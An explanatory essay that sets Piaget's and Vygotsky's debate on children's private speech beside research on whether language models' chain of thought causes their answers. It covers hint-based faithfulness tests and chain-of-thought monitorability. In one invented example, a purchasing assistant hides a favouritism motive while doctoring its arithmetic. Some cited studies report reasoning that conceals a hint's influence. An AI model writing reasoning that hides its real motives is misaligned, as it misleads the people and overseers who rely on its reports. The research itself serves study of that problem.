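# Private speech and chain of thought: whether a language model's written reasoning helps it perform or only accompanies its performance

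## What private speech and chain of thought are, and how a cause is told from a by-product

Private speech is talking aloud to oneself, usually while doing a task. Young children do it a lot. Psychologists have argued since the 1920s about whether it helps children do the task or only accompanies it. In the 2020s, computer scientists began a similar argument about language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Many of these models write out reasoning before they answer. This reasoning often looks like a person thinking aloud, and on many problems the models' answers are better when they write it, but neither fact settles whether it helps produce the answer.

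### Children's talk to themselves

Kohlberg, Yaeger and Hjertholm (1968) recorded a typical case in *Private Speech*. David, aged three and a half, was building with Tinkertoys while an observer sat at a desk across the room. "The wheels go here, the wheels go here," he said, then announced that he had to start all over. He asked aloud whether anybody knew why, and answered, "Because I needed it to go a different way."

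The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget described such talk in 1923 and called it egocentric speech, meaning that the child does not adapt it to a listener. The name reflects his theory that young children cannot yet separate their own point of view from other people's. Most psychologists now prefer the neutral term private speech, which Winsler, in *Still Talking to Ourselves after All These Years*, traces to work that John Flavell published in 1966. Inner speech is silent talk to oneself, which Alderson-Day and Fernyhough (2015), in *Inner Speech*, define as the experience of language without audible articulation. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who rejected Piaget's account, thought that private speech turns into inner speech as the child grows, a change psychologists call internalisation.

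### How a language model writes its reasoning

A language model handles text in tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. To produce one token, the model runs the text so far through a fixed series of layers. This run, called a forward pass, gives a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. So once a model has written "6 + 1 = 7", that line is part of the input for every later token.

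Chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. At first users had to ask for it in the prompt. Developers now train some language models, called reasoning models, to write a long chain of thought before answering. They do this mostly by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when its final answer is right and so favours whatever reasoning tends to lead to right answers.

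A language model generates its reasoning and its answer as one sequence. *CausalFlip* (2026) defines the output *z* as the reasoning tokens *s* followed by the answer tokens *y*, and gives each token *z*ₜ a probability p(*z*ₜ | *x*, *z*₍<ₜ₎) that depends on the question *x* and all the output tokens before it. The answer can therefore depend on every word of the reasoning, but it doesn't necessarily do so.

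Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give a reason to expect that a model sometimes has to use its written reasoning. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones within a forward pass. While working on a new token, the model can consult internal states it computed for earlier tokens, but a result that first appears in a high layer can reach a low layer only if the model writes it as a token and processes that token on the next pass. A calculation with more sequential steps than the layers can carry out must therefore go through the text at some point, and Korbak and colleagues compare the text to working memory. For a short problem, the layers alone may be enough.

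These texts resemble children's private speech, but it is hard to draw conclusions from the resemblance. Liang, Tay and Dennis (2026), in *Private speech*, told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without reasoning training, that it was a three- or four-year-old alone in a room with building blocks. They sorted its 509 utterances, such as "Ooo, blocky!", into ten categories that psychologists use for children, including plans, exclamations and commands to oneself. The mix of categories correlated at 0.93 with that in a recent study of Turkish children in free play, but at only 0.01 with that in an older study in which children had a set thing to build. The resemblance therefore depends heavily on which group of children the model is compared with. Since there were no actual blocks, the model's talk could not have helped it build anything, however childlike it sounded.

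### The causal diagram

The question sets up the model's internal state, meaning the pattern of activity in its layers. That state produces the written text and also influences the answer. The dispute is over whether the text influences the answer too. If it doesn't, the text is epiphenomenal, meaning it is a by-product with no effect on the answer.

Watching a model work will not show whether its written reasoning contributes to its answer, because a good internal state would produce good text and a good answer together even if the text had no effect. Studies of children have the same problem. In a 1963 study by Klein, which Kohlberg and colleagues review, children who finished a puzzle made more than twice as many remarks about the task as children who failed, while the two groups did not differ in irrelevant chatter. The talk may have helped, but Kohlberg and colleagues point out that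 a more absorbed child might both talk about the task more and solve it more often. *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* raises the same doubt about children who talked to themselves while playing a game, since more talk may just reflect more engagement.

To test whether the talk is a cause or a by-product, researchers can change it, keep everything else the same, and see whether performance changes. This is awkward to do with people. The usual method is articulatory suppression, in which people repeat irrelevant words, such as the days of the week, so that they cannot talk to themselves during a task. Any second task might distract them, so Alderson-Day and Fernyhough recommend comparing the effect of suppression with that of a non-verbal task such as tapping. With a language model, the experimenter can edit the written reasoning directly.

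Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, tested whether the written reasoning causes the answer in several models that are now old. In one kind of test they kept the prompt and corrupted the reasoning, for instance by replacing its numbers with random ones. In the other they kept the reasoning and altered the prompt, adding a remark such as "I think the correct answer is" followed by a wrong answer. On school word problems, GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell from 0.742 to 0.018 when the reasoning was corrupted, but was 0.746 when the misleading remark was added. Bao and colleagues call this pattern a causal chain, in which the prompt shapes the text and the text determines the answer. When the same model added six- and nine-digit numbers, corrupting the reasoning barely lowered accuracy, from 0.782 to 0.764, while the misleading remark lowered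 it to 0.228. They call this pattern a common cause, in which the prompt produces both the text and the answer, and the text does not affect the answer.

The scheme's other two patterns are full connection, in which both the prompt and the written reasoning affect the answer, and isolation, in which neither does. In isolation, the answer depends only on the question itself or on chance.

The size of an effect is usually more informative than these labels, because an arrow counts as present in the diagram whenever the effect is statistically significant, however small it is. In the follow-up, *Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025), a misleading remark lowered the accuracy of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on addition from 0.996 to 0.978, which was enough to change its label from causal chain to full connection.

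### Influence, need and faithfulness

People who ask whether a chain of thought is "real" reasoning may be asking whether the text affects the answer, whether the model needs the text to get the answer, or whether the text truthfully reports the process that produced the answer, which researchers call faithfulness. A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others, and much of the disagreement in the field comes from treating evidence on one as evidence on another.

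Influence is the easiest to test. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took reasoning that had led a model to a correct answer, put a mistake into one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue from there. They call a step load-bearing if changing it changes what follows. Across 21,238 such continuations by Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, 27.8% followed the mistake to a wrong answer. In the rest, the model either ignored the mistake or corrected it. The split between these two is unclear because it varied widely with the instructions given to the model that classified the continuations, but the 27.8% figure hardly depends on those instructions. Jia and Mu claim only that the text constrains the answer in these cases, not that it describes the model's internal computation.

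A model may write out reasoning that it does not need. Korbak and colleagues distinguish the necessity to think out loud from the propensity to do it. Testing for necessity means removing the text and seeing whether the model does worse. But *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) argues that even when a model scores better with reasoning than without, the computation that decides its answer may still bypass the text. The paper tests this by overwriting the model's internal activity at the reasoning tokens and comparing the damage with that from matched overwriting elsewhere. For some models and tasks, the difference was close to zero, although the reasoning read plausibly.

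Written reasoning can influence a model's answer even when the model doesn't need it to answer correctly. Suppose a model can correctly name the capital of Australia without any written reasoning. If someone edits its reasoning to read "the capital is Sydney", it may well answer Sydney.

Faithfulness is harder to test, because the experimenter must know something about the real process independently of the text. The common trick is to plant a hint. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, told models that a Stanford professor favoured a randomly chosen option, picked out the cases where the model switched to that option, and checked whether its reasoning admitted to using the hint. They also measured how probable the model found its final answer after each step of reasoning. In R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that learned from the output of a stronger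 reasoning model, the reasoning often kept quiet about the hint while the probability of the hinted answer climbed step by step. This is a rationalisation that seems to steer the answer. In the reasoning model QwQ-32B they found the reverse: text that openly credited the hint, and a probability that was high before the first step and hardly moved. (A rising probability is weaker evidence than an edit, since it might rise because the model has had more passes to compute, whatever the words.)

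A model can also need its written reasoning and still leave something important out of it. For example, a purchasing assistant might have to compare three suppliers over five years and be unable to do the sums without writing them down. It favours one supplier because an earlier message mentioned that the boss's brother owns it, so it leaves that supplier's delivery fees out of the total. The assistant needs every line of the arithmetic, but never writes down its motive. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) cautions that a few lines of prose cannot record everything that goes on in a large network, so some omissions make a report incomplete without making it false. I think most readers would still call the purchasing assistant's report misleading, though not every missing detail conceals a motive.

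### Direct and indirect effects

Statisticians can measure how much the reasoning text affects the answer. They split the effect of a hint into a direct effect, which reaches the answer without passing through the text, and an indirect effect, which passes through it. To separate the two, they pair the question from one run with the text from another.

Here is an invented example. A misleading hint raises the chance of a particular wrong answer from 0.20 to 0.70. The experimenter then tries the two mixed cases, and gets these chances of the wrong answer:

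| | Text from the run without the hint | Text from the run with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Question without the hint | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Question with the hint | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Adding the hint while keeping the unhinted text raises the chance from 0.20 to 0.30, so the direct effect is 0.10. Leaving out the hint but using the hinted run's text raises it from 0.20 to 0.60, so the indirect effect is 0.40. Here the two add up to the total effect of 0.50, but they don't always, because a hint and a text can strengthen or weaken each other's effects. If the text were epiphenomenal, the chance would be 0.20 without the hint and 0.70 with it, whichever text the experimenter used.

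Zaman and Srivastava made this calculation for three small models on three sets of multiple-choice questions, using reasoning that did not mention the hint. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was distinguishable from zero in every case. The direct effect was larger than the indirect effect for Gemma-3-4B on two of the question sets, and the indirect effect was larger for Llama-3-8B on two. So reasoning can carry a hint's influence without mentioning the hint. However, the model they used to detect mentions of the hint was unreliable, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%, so some of the reasoning may have mentioned it after all.

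A large indirect effect may also be the result of copying. If the hinted text ends with "so the answer is B", the model may copy the B, even if its answer in the original run was fixed before it wrote any reasoning. Cutting the text off before the answer appears guards against the most direct form of copying.

A small direct effect can also mislead, because reasoning may influence an answer indirectly. Fu and colleagues separated DeepSeek-R1's long private "thinking" from the tidier steps it writes afterwards. Scrambling the thinking while keeping the later steps barely changed the model's accuracy on addition (0.996 to 0.994), whereas scrambling the later steps cut it to 0.278. If the thinking affects the answer, it most likely does so by shaping the later steps, and the experiment couldn't detect this because it kept those steps intact.

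### Three readings of written reasoning

Philosophers face a similar choice about inner speech. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inner Speech* (2023) sets out the views that it expresses thoughts, that it facilitates them, and that it sometimes is the thought, and notes that one can hold more than one of these at once. For language models there are three main readings:

- On the scaffold reading, written reasoning helps cause the answer through what it says.
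- On the by-product reading, the model settles the answer internally and the written reasoning only accompanies it.
- On the extra-computation reading, the tokens help by adding computing steps, whatever they say.

A model might fit one reading on long multiplication and another on a question of common knowledge. Swapping texts, as in the hint example, cannot separate all three readings. If the swapped texts are equally long, the by-product and extra-computation readings both predict no change in the answer. Telling those two apart requires an experiment that removes the tokens altogether.

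## What Piaget and Vygotsky claimed about children's talk to themselves

Vygotsky thought that children use self-talk to solve problems. On the scaffold reading, language models use their written reasoning in much the same way. Vygotsky described Piaget as believing that the talk accompanies what the child is doing without changing it, and then dies away. Piaget's 1923 text is less clear-cut than this description, and in 1962 he accepted much of Vygotsky's account.

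### The Geneva recordings

Piaget (1923), in *Le langage et la pensée chez l'enfant*, studied two boys of six and a half, whom he calls Lev and Pie, at the Maison des Petits in Geneva. Children at this school drew, built, modelled and played number games as they liked, and could talk as much as they wanted. For about a month, two observers each followed one boy during the morning class and wrote down everything he said, with the context. They recorded about 1,400 remarks by Lev and 1,500 by Pie.

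Piaget sorted the remarks by the purpose they served. He called a remark egocentric if the child did not care whom he was talking to or whether anyone was listening, and he divided egocentric speech into three kinds:

- In repetition, the child says words for the pleasure of saying them. When a teacher taught another child the word "celluloid", Lev, who was drawing at a different table, came out with "luloïd... léloïd".
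- In monologue, the child talks to nobody, as if thinking aloud. Pie, who had to pick a number to illustrate, chanted "number 9" several times and announced that he was now going to do the 9.
- In collective monologue, the child talks about himself in front of others without making sure that they listen. Pie told a girl named Béa that his tram had no wagons and got no answer. He told another child the same thing, again got no answer, and didn't seem to mind.

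Everything else (information, criticism, commands, questions and answers) he called socialised speech.

Repetition made up about 1% of Lev's remarks and 2% of Pie's, monologue 15% and 5%, and collective monologue 23% and 30%. Piaget then left out answers, because their number depends on how often other people question the child. Of the remaining remarks, which he called spontaneous, 47% of Lev's and 43% of Pie's were egocentric. He called this share the "coefficient of egocentrism". In his closing summary he gives it as 44 to 47%, and Vygotsky, in *Thinking and Speaking*, an abridged English version of his 1934 book, repeats those figures as shares of all the recorded talk. But with answers included, the shares were 39% for Lev and 37% for Pie.

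The figure came from only two boys, and Piaget called his conclusions provisional. But it held up reasonably well within the school. Four people who classified the material agreed to within 2 or 3%, and about 1,500 remarks from a roomful of children gave a coefficient of 0.45.

A bigger problem is that the coefficient depends partly on how attentive the other children were. When a child talked about himself, Piaget counted the remark as collective monologue unless the child was working with the listener or the remark started a dialogue. So if Lev said he was drawing a boat, the remark would count as socialised if his neighbour asked about the boat, but as egocentric if the neighbour ignored him.

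Piaget attributed all this to the young child's failure to separate his own point of view from other people's, not to selfishness. He wrote that the child talks to his neighbours constantly but "rarely places himself at their point of view" (English translation excerpted in New Learning Online's *Piaget on the Language and Thought of the Child*). The child says "he", "it" and "mine" without explaining what he means, because it does not occur to him that anyone might fail to follow. Piaget could not understand the notebooks of the boys' remarks without the observers' notes on what was going on.

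Piaget gave two reasons why egocentric speech lasts so long. Children under seven or eight have no sustained social life with one another, and when they play together, they communicate by gesture and movement as much as by words. He thought that children under seven think egocentrically even when they are with others. Adults' private thinking is social, in his view, because they imagine other people's responses, as a scientist working alone does when she argues in her head with colleagues who might object.

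If this is right, egocentric speech should decline as children begin to work together. An observer went back to Lev when he was seven and recorded almost 600 more remarks. Lev's coefficient had dropped from 0.47 to 0.27.

### How far Piaget thought the talk was useless

According to Vygotsky, Piaget held that egocentric speech "does not fulfil any realistically useful function" and that it atrophies as the child nears school age. In a later chapter of the same book, in the fuller translation *Thinking and Speech*, Vygotsky (1934) compares the child's activity to a melody that, for Piaget, the talk accompanies without changing.

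Piaget concluded that the words in a child's monologue serve "to accompany, reinforce or supplant action". He described Pie's chanting about the number 9 as a stimulant, and thought that such a stimulant sometimes speeds up the action. He also called it dangerous, because a child may enjoy talking so much that he forgets to do anything else. He borrowed a comparison from the French psychologist Pierre Janet, in which a man who wants to get somewhere can walk, or can stand still like an opera chorus and sing "let us march". One of the children in Geneva kept telling a tortoise that it was moving forward, and finally ordered it to walk.

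"Epiphenomenal" is therefore too strong a word for Piaget's view, because he thought talk could affect what a child did. It could change how many drawings a boy finished, either by urging him on or by taking the place of drawing. But Piaget gave talk no part in working out what to do. On his account, Pie's chant might have kept him drawing, but it did not help him decide how to represent a nine. Piaget measured none of these effects, so they are impressions from watching the children.

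Vygotsky's summary is more accurate about what happens to the talk as children grow older. Piaget called monologue a primitive and childish function of language and expected it to disappear gradually between early childhood and adulthood. In Vygotsky's summary, however, the curve drops to zero at the start of school age, while Lev still had a coefficient of 0.27 at age seven.

Vygotsky's summary is also questionable on which kind of speech comes first. He says that for Piaget social speech follows egocentric speech. In his discussion of monologue, however, Piaget says that monologue comes neither before nor after the socialised forms, and that both grow out of an early state in which cries and words merely accompany actions. Piaget is not quite consistent, because later in the same chapter he says that speech reinforces the individual's own activity before it serves to share thoughts, which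 is closer to the view Vygotsky attacks.

### Vygotsky's order: social, egocentric, inner

Vygotsky set out his objections in a preface to the 1932 Russian edition of Piaget's first two books. He thought that a child's speech is social from the start, because its first function is contact with other people. In his account, the child at first uses the same speech for every purpose. It later divides into communicative speech, which is for others, and egocentric speech, which is for oneself. Egocentric speech then becomes silent inner speech.

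Vygotsky thought the change from speech for others to speech for oneself was one case of a general law that children first carry out the higher mental functions with other people and later carry them out on their own. Suppose a mother helps her son with a puzzle by asking where the corner piece goes. Later, when he does the puzzle alone, he asks the same question aloud and then looks for the place. Later still, he only thinks the question. In Vygotsky's account, the boy is using on himself a method he first met in conversation.

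Vygotsky therefore interpreted the decline in audible talk differently from Piaget. He compared it to a child's switch from counting on his fingers to counting in his head.

Vygotsky also reports that the form of the talk changes with age. At three, a child's talk to himself is hardly different from his talk to others, and at seven it differs most and is hardest for others to follow. A three-year-old might say "I'm putting the red one on top", while a seven-year-old might say only "red... top". If egocentric speech came from a failure to consider the listener, it should instead become easier to understand as the child outgrows that failure. As the amount of talk falls, its special features grow stronger, and Vygotsky thought these two trends made sense together only if the talk was turning into inner speech.

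This is a better argument than the falling curve alone, because it uses a fact that Piaget's theory does not readily explain. It would be stronger with counts, since Vygotsky says that the differences rise from almost nothing to nearly 100% but doesn't say how he scored them. Older children may also just keep most of their thoughts to themselves, so that an observer hears only fragments, which are hard to follow.

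### Talk when something goes wrong

Vygotsky and his colleagues tried to find out what sets off egocentric speech by arranging activities much like those in Geneva and adding obstacles. A child getting ready to draw would find that he had no paper, or no pencil of the colour he needed. One child asked himself where the blue pencil was, then decided to draw with the red one and wet it, because it would "become dark and look like blue".

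With such obstacles, the coefficient of egocentric speech was almost double both Piaget's figure for the same age and Vygotsky's own figure for children who met no obstacle, which was slightly lower than Piaget's.

The result shows when children talk to themselves, but not what the talk does for them. The child with the red pencil may have found the solution by talking, or he may have found it first and then put it into words. Vygotsky explains the increase with two ideas from Piaget's book, that an obstacle makes people aware of something they had been doing automatically and that speech expresses this awareness. Given those ideas, we would expect more talk when the pencil is missing even if the talk only showed that the child had noticed.

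Vygotsky used an incident to show that children's talk to themselves can change what they do. A boy aged five and a half was halfway through drawing a streetcar when his pencil point broke. He pressed hard to finish a wheel, but left only a colourless groove in the paper. He muttered "It's broken", put the pencil down, and used watercolours to paint a streetcar that had broken in an accident. He kept talking to himself now and then about the change. Vygotsky thought the remark had so plainly altered the drawing that nobody could mistake it for a by-product.

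The boy's remark about his pencil seems to have led to his idea about the streetcar, but the example is less conclusive than Vygotsky makes it sound. Seeing the broken pencil and the unfinished wheel might have given the boy both the remark and the idea for the new picture. To test whether the remark contributed to the idea, a researcher would have to compare boys who say "It's broken" when their pencils break with boys who are kept from speaking when theirs do.

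Vygotsky also observed that the talk comes earlier in an action as children get older. Younger children tend to comment at the end of an action or at a turning point. The talk then moves to the middle of the action, and finally to the beginning, where it can serve as a plan. He compared this to the way children name their drawings. A small child draws something and then decides what it is, an older child names it when it is half done, and a still older child says beforehand what he will draw. A remark made beforehand could have guided the drawing, unlike a comment on a finished one, but it might also merely announce a decision the child has already made.

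When older children met the same obstacles, they often looked the situation over in silence and then solved the problem. When asked what they had been thinking, they gave answers that resembled what the preschoolers said aloud. Vygotsky concluded that the older children were carrying out the same mental operations in inner speech. They may have been, but a child asked to explain his thoughts has to put them into words even if he didn't think them in words.

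Aleksei Leontiev, a colleague of Vygotsky, found a similar progression around 1930 with coloured cards in place of speech. He asked people a series of questions, some of them about colours, and told them not to name two forbidden colours and not to name any colour twice. He then gave them coloured cards to help them keep track, for instance by setting aside each card once they had named its colour. The cards made little difference to the youngest children, who did not know how to use them. Older schoolchildren made far fewer mistakes with the cards than without. Adults did fairly well without the cards and gained less from them.

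Vygotsky took this to mean that adults keep the record in their heads, having turned an outward aid into an inward one. On this view, an aid makes little difference to beginners, who cannot use it yet, or to experts, who no longer need it, so a test given at only one age could easily mislead. But the adult result may have a simpler explanation. Adults may just have had better memories, and they made fewer mistakes to begin with, which left less room for the cards to help. Because the study tested cards rather than speech, it supports Vygotsky's general idea about aids more than his account of private speech.

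### Companions who could not understand

Vygotsky wanted an experiment that would decide between the two theories. He reasoned that if egocentric speech comes from a failure to adapt to other people, it should increase when a child is cut off from others, because the pressure to adapt is removed. If it is instead social speech that the child has not yet fully separated from talking to others, it should decrease without a social setting. He tested this by removing three features that egocentric speech shares with ordinary conversation, one at a time.

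Vygotsky first tested whether egocentric speech depends on the child's belief that others understand it. He put children among companions who were deaf or spoke a different language, and kept the rest of the situation the same. Egocentric speech fell to zero in most cases and to about an eighth of its earlier level in the rest.

Next, he took away the children's usual company. Some children sat among unfamiliar children they did not talk to, some sat at a corner table away from the others, and some were alone. The experimenter left the room halfway through. The children talked to themselves six times as much in the ordinary situation as in this one.

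Finally, he made it hard for the children to speak aloud or to hear themselves. He seated the child far from the others in a large hall, drowned out the voices with an orchestra or other loud noise, or told the child to speak only very quietly or in a soundless whisper. Here the ratio was 5.4 to one.

These effects are large, and all are in the direction Vygotsky predicted. They count against Piaget's claim that Pie would have said much the same things if he had been alone. But Vygotsky exaggerates the contradiction. He credits Piaget with observing that egocentric speech occurs in company and not when the child is alone, whereas Piaget mentions how often children soliloquise alone in a room. Piaget also thought that the listener acts as a stimulant in collective monologue, which made up most of the egocentric speech he recorded (30 of Pie's 37 percentage points). If he was right, removing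 the listener should reduce this kind of talk.

It is also unclear what Vygotsky counted. Piaget's coefficient is the proportion of a child's spontaneous remarks that are egocentric. A child alone in a room has nobody to inform or command, so nearly everything he says should be egocentric and the coefficient should rise, even if he hardly speaks. Vygotsky presumably counted the amount of egocentric talk, but he does not say so in his account of the experiments, or give the number of children or their ages. Some of his changes could also have quietened a child for other reasons. A child among strangers may be shy, and one told to whisper may find it easier to say nothing.

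Vygotsky does not report whether the children did worse when they stopped talking. His theory implies that they should have, at least on difficult tasks, unless they could manage in silence. He had found several ways to suppress the talk, so he could have compared the children's drawings or constructions with and without it. Without that comparison, his experiments are evidence about where private speech comes from but do not show that it helps.

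Piaget later published figures that also show how much the listener matters. In a chapter added to the third edition of his book in the late 1940s, he describes a boy named Hans, whose mother, A. Leuzinger-Schuler, recorded his talk. Shortly after Hans turned three, 71% of his spontaneous remarks in the presence of an adult were egocentric. A few months later, the figure with other children was 56%. By the age of four, the two figures were nearly equal, at 43.5% with an adult and 46% with other children.

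His longest monologues came when he was with an adult. Piaget thought this was because a small child feels so completely understood by his mother that talking to himself and talking to her seem the same. This is close to Vygotsky's idea that the child has not yet separated speech for himself from speech for others, and it fits the finding that children fell silent among companions who could not understand them.

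### Piaget's reply

Vygotsky died in 1934, and Piaget did not read his criticisms until about 25 years after they appeared. Piaget's response, *Comments on Vygotsky's critical remarks* (1962), is friendly and concedes a lot. He found Vygotsky's observations on blocked activity "of very great interest". He was "in complete agreement" with the hypotheses that egocentric speech is the starting point of inner speech, and that inner speech can then serve logical thinking as well as fantasy.

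This was a smaller reversal than it seems, because Piaget had already accepted part of the idea in the chapter of the late 1940s. Alexander Luria, another of Vygotsky's colleagues, had compared children's egocentric speech to adults' inner speech. Piaget called the comparison excellent as far as function goes, but added that the two differ in structure.

Piaget also gave up on his coefficient. Other researchers had found very different values in different settings. Vygotsky cites the psychologist William Stern, who pointed to a lower coefficient in a German kindergarten with more group activity and to mainly social speech among children at home. Vygotsky argued that Piaget's numbers held only for the kindergarten where he got them. In 1962 Piaget agreed that the values varied greatly and that, contrary to his early hopes, the coefficient was not a valid measure of egocentrism in thought or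 even in speech.

Piaget kept the concept of egocentrism and thought Vygotsky had failed to appreciate it as the main obstacle to co-operation. When children under seven play marbles, he noted, each plays in their own way and all of them win, because they have not grasped that they are competing under shared rules. He found the same failing in new lecturers, who speak only from their own point of view, so their students cannot follow them. Such a lecturer's talk is social in the sense that he means to address the audience, but Piaget would not call it fully socialised, because the lecturer has not adapted it to what the students know. He objected for the same reason when Vygotsky called egocentric and communicative speech equally social.

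This last disagreement is about why people misunderstand each other, and it has little bearing on whether talking to oneself helps with a task. A child might be poor at seeing his friend's point of view and still use his own chatter to help him build a tower. In his reply, Piaget accepted that inner speech can serve logical thinking, but he did not say that a six-year-old's audible talk already does. He also did not address the experiments with deaf companions, isolation and noise, because they are in chapter 7 of Vygotsky's book and he had been sent only chapter 2 and excerpts from chapter 6.

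### Where the predictions differ

The two views, taken as they stood before 1962, lead to different expectations on four points:

| | Vygotsky | Piaget |
|---|---|---|
| The task gets harder | The child talks to himself more | No particular reason for a change |
| Nobody is there to listen | He talks much less | He talks about as much (or more, as Vygotsky reads Piaget) |
| The child grows up | The talk becomes silent and goes on as inner speech | The talk gives way to speech adapted to others |
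| Effect on performance | What he says helps him plan and solve the task | The talk may spur him on or distract him, but does not help him work out what to do |

Piaget's entry for harder tasks is an inference, because his 1923 study did not vary difficulty. He could fairly easily explain an increase in self-talk on harder tasks by saying that obstacles make children aware of what they are doing and that speech expresses this awareness. Vygotsky's theory therefore requires self-talk to increase with difficulty, while Piaget's is only compatible with an increase.

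Piaget and Vygotsky both expected children to talk aloud to themselves less as they grow older, so observing that decline doesn't help decide between their theories. Evidence about what replaces the talk would be more useful. If Vygotsky is right, observers might notice whispers and moving lips as the talk becomes silent, and preventing older children or adults from talking silently to themselves should make them worse at some tasks. Piaget's original theory gives no reason to expect either result.

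Piaget and Vygotsky's disagreement matters most for how self-talk affects performance, which neither man measured. The effect is also easy to misjudge. If children talk to themselves more when they are stuck, as Vygotsky found, the children who talk most will often be the ones who are struggling. Talk could then be correlated with failure even if it helped every one of those children.

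## Whether self-talk helps people perform

To find out whether self-talk improves performance, some psychologists after Piaget and Vygotsky counted how much children talk to themselves at different ages and on different tasks. Others stopped people from talking to themselves, or told them to do it, and measured how well they did. The counts mostly support Vygotsky's account of how private speech develops. The experiments show that self-talk, aloud or silent, helps with some tasks, especially those that require keeping a rule, a name or a sequence in mind.

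### Self-talk at different ages

Piaget expected egocentric speech to decline steadily as children mature. Vygotsky's theory implies a rise and then a fall, because children must learn to direct speech at themselves before they learn to do it silently. Kohlberg and colleagues tested these predictions on 112 children aged four to ten, who made sticker designs while an adult beside them did the same and said little. Private speech made up about 18% of what the four-year-olds said and had almost disappeared by age ten.

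A decline over those years fits both theories, so Kohlberg and colleagues also compared bright children with average ones. The bright children used more private speech than the average children at age four, and used less only at later ages. If private speech were a sign of immaturity, they should have used less at every age. IQ correlated with private speech at 0.40 among four- and five-year-olds, after allowing for how much each child talked in total, but the correlation was close to zero among six- and seven-year-olds. Private speech seems to rise and then fall in all the children, and to do so sooner in the bright ones.

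The evidence for the rise is thin, though. Average children seemed to talk to themselves more between four and about seven, but Kohlberg and colleagues admitted that this comparison between different children was hardly clear enough to support the claim. They found a similar pattern when they retested some of the children a year later, but they retested only 26, in age groups of five to nine children each.

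The retest also showed that the kind of private speech changed with age. At six, the children mostly made comments that guided what they were doing. By eight or nine, the most common kind was muttering too quiet for the adult to make out, as Vygotsky's theory would predict.

Winsler and Naglieri (2003) studied internalisation on a much larger scale in *Overt and Covert Verbal Problem-Solving Strategies*, with 2,156 participants aged 5 to 17. The share who talked aloud to themselves fell from 43% among the youngest to 10% among the oldest, but the share who used words in any form, including silently, stayed near 60%. This strongly supports Vygotsky's claim that self-talk continues silently. However, researchers can learn about silent speech only by asking, and a five-year-old is probably worse at noticing it than a fifteen-year-old, so the true total may change more with age than it appears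 to.

Memory tests can detect silent speech without asking people about it. Children aged about seven and over are worse at remembering a row of pictures if the pictures' names sound alike, which suggests that they are silently naming them. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough report that this effect is larger in children who talk to themselves more while solving a planning puzzle. The starting age of seven is in doubt, because younger children remember so few pictures of any kind that similar names can hardly lower their scores.

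### Self-talk on harder tasks

Vygotsky had found that obstacles nearly doubled the coefficient of egocentric speech. Kohlberg and colleagues tried to repeat this with 34 American and Norwegian children aged four and a half to five. Each child strung beads, did an easy jigsaw, built a tower of blocks and did a hard jigsaw, in that order. The children talked to themselves more during the jigsaws than during the other two tasks, and more during the hard jigsaw than the easy one.

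Kohlberg and colleagues thought the extra talk was more than frustration, like an adult's swearing, because it increased with difficulty only on the jigsaws, which took more thought than beads or blocks. The children's complaints give this view some support, since they remarked on the difficulty of the tower 11 times and of the easy jigsaw only 6 times, yet talked to themselves more during the jigsaw. The fixed order of the tasks weakens the experiment, because the hard jigsaw always came last, when the children had had the most time to get used to the experimenter.

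Later work suggests that self-talk drops off again when a task gets too hard. *Self‐directed speech and attention deficit hyperactive disorder‐like behaviours* (2025) describes a study in which Fernyhough and Fradley filmed children of five and six doing the Tower of London, a puzzle in which they move pieces between pegs to match a target arrangement. The children talked little on the easy problems, most on those of intermediate difficulty, and little again on the hardest. Fernyhough and Fradley suggested that children can do the easy problems without talking, and that on the hardest ones talking doesn't work, so they try something else or fail. A researcher who used only easy and very hard problems might therefore conclude that difficulty doesn't affect how much children talk.

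### Why these counts cannot show that talk helps

Hard problems produce both more talk and more mistakes. A textbook figure from Macmillan's *Young children's strategy choices in (a) addition, (b) subtraction, and (c) multiplication* shows the same pattern in arithmetic. Children of four and five usually remember the answer to 2 + 2, but for 4 + 3 they tend to count aloud or on their fingers. The sums they count on most are also the ones they most often get wrong, but this is no reason to think that counting causes the mistakes.

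Differences between children also make it hard to tell whether self-talk helps. Winsler and Naglieri found that talking aloud was associated with better performance only among the five-year-olds. Talking aloud may have stopped helping after that age, or the more capable older children may have gone silent, leaving the weaker ones to do most of the talking.

Some children also talk to themselves without benefiting from it. Winsler borrows two terms from research on children's memory strategies. A child with a production deficiency could use a strategy effectively but doesn't do so unprompted. A child with a utilisation deficiency uses the strategy, but it doesn't help, perhaps because using it still takes too much effort. A group that includes both kinds of children may show no link between talk and success, even though talk would help many of them.

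Not all audible talk is for the speaker's own use. When three- and four-year-olds tried a new sorting task, they commented aloud more often if someone else was in the room, but their mumbled and incomplete remarks were about as common either way. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough take this to mean that the commentary is partly social. If so, a simple count of remarks mixes talk that might guide the child with talk meant for other people.

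### Stopping people from talking

Researchers get around these problems with articulatory suppression. The most consistent results come from task switching in adults. People take longer to work down a list of numbers when they alternate between adding three and subtracting three than when they only add on one list and only subtract on another. Psychologists call the extra time the switch cost.

Emerson and Miyake (2003) had adults do this kind of arithmetic while repeating irrelevant words, while tapping a foot, or with no second task. Repeating words increased the switch cost more than tapping did. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough report that the effect shrank when the page clearly showed which operation came next, and that it was no larger when the arithmetic was harder. People seem to have used self-talk to remember which operation came next, rather than to do the arithmetic itself.

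A follow-up by Miyake and colleagues supports this explanation. People switched between two kinds of judgement, and before each one they saw either a full word such as SHAPE or just its first letter. Repeating irrelevant words increased the switch cost after the letter but not after the word. People were probably turning "S" into "shape" silently, and the repetition interfered with this. A general distraction should have slowed them down in both cases. This is good evidence for a human version of the scaffold reading, because people were helped by the particular word that the cue left out.

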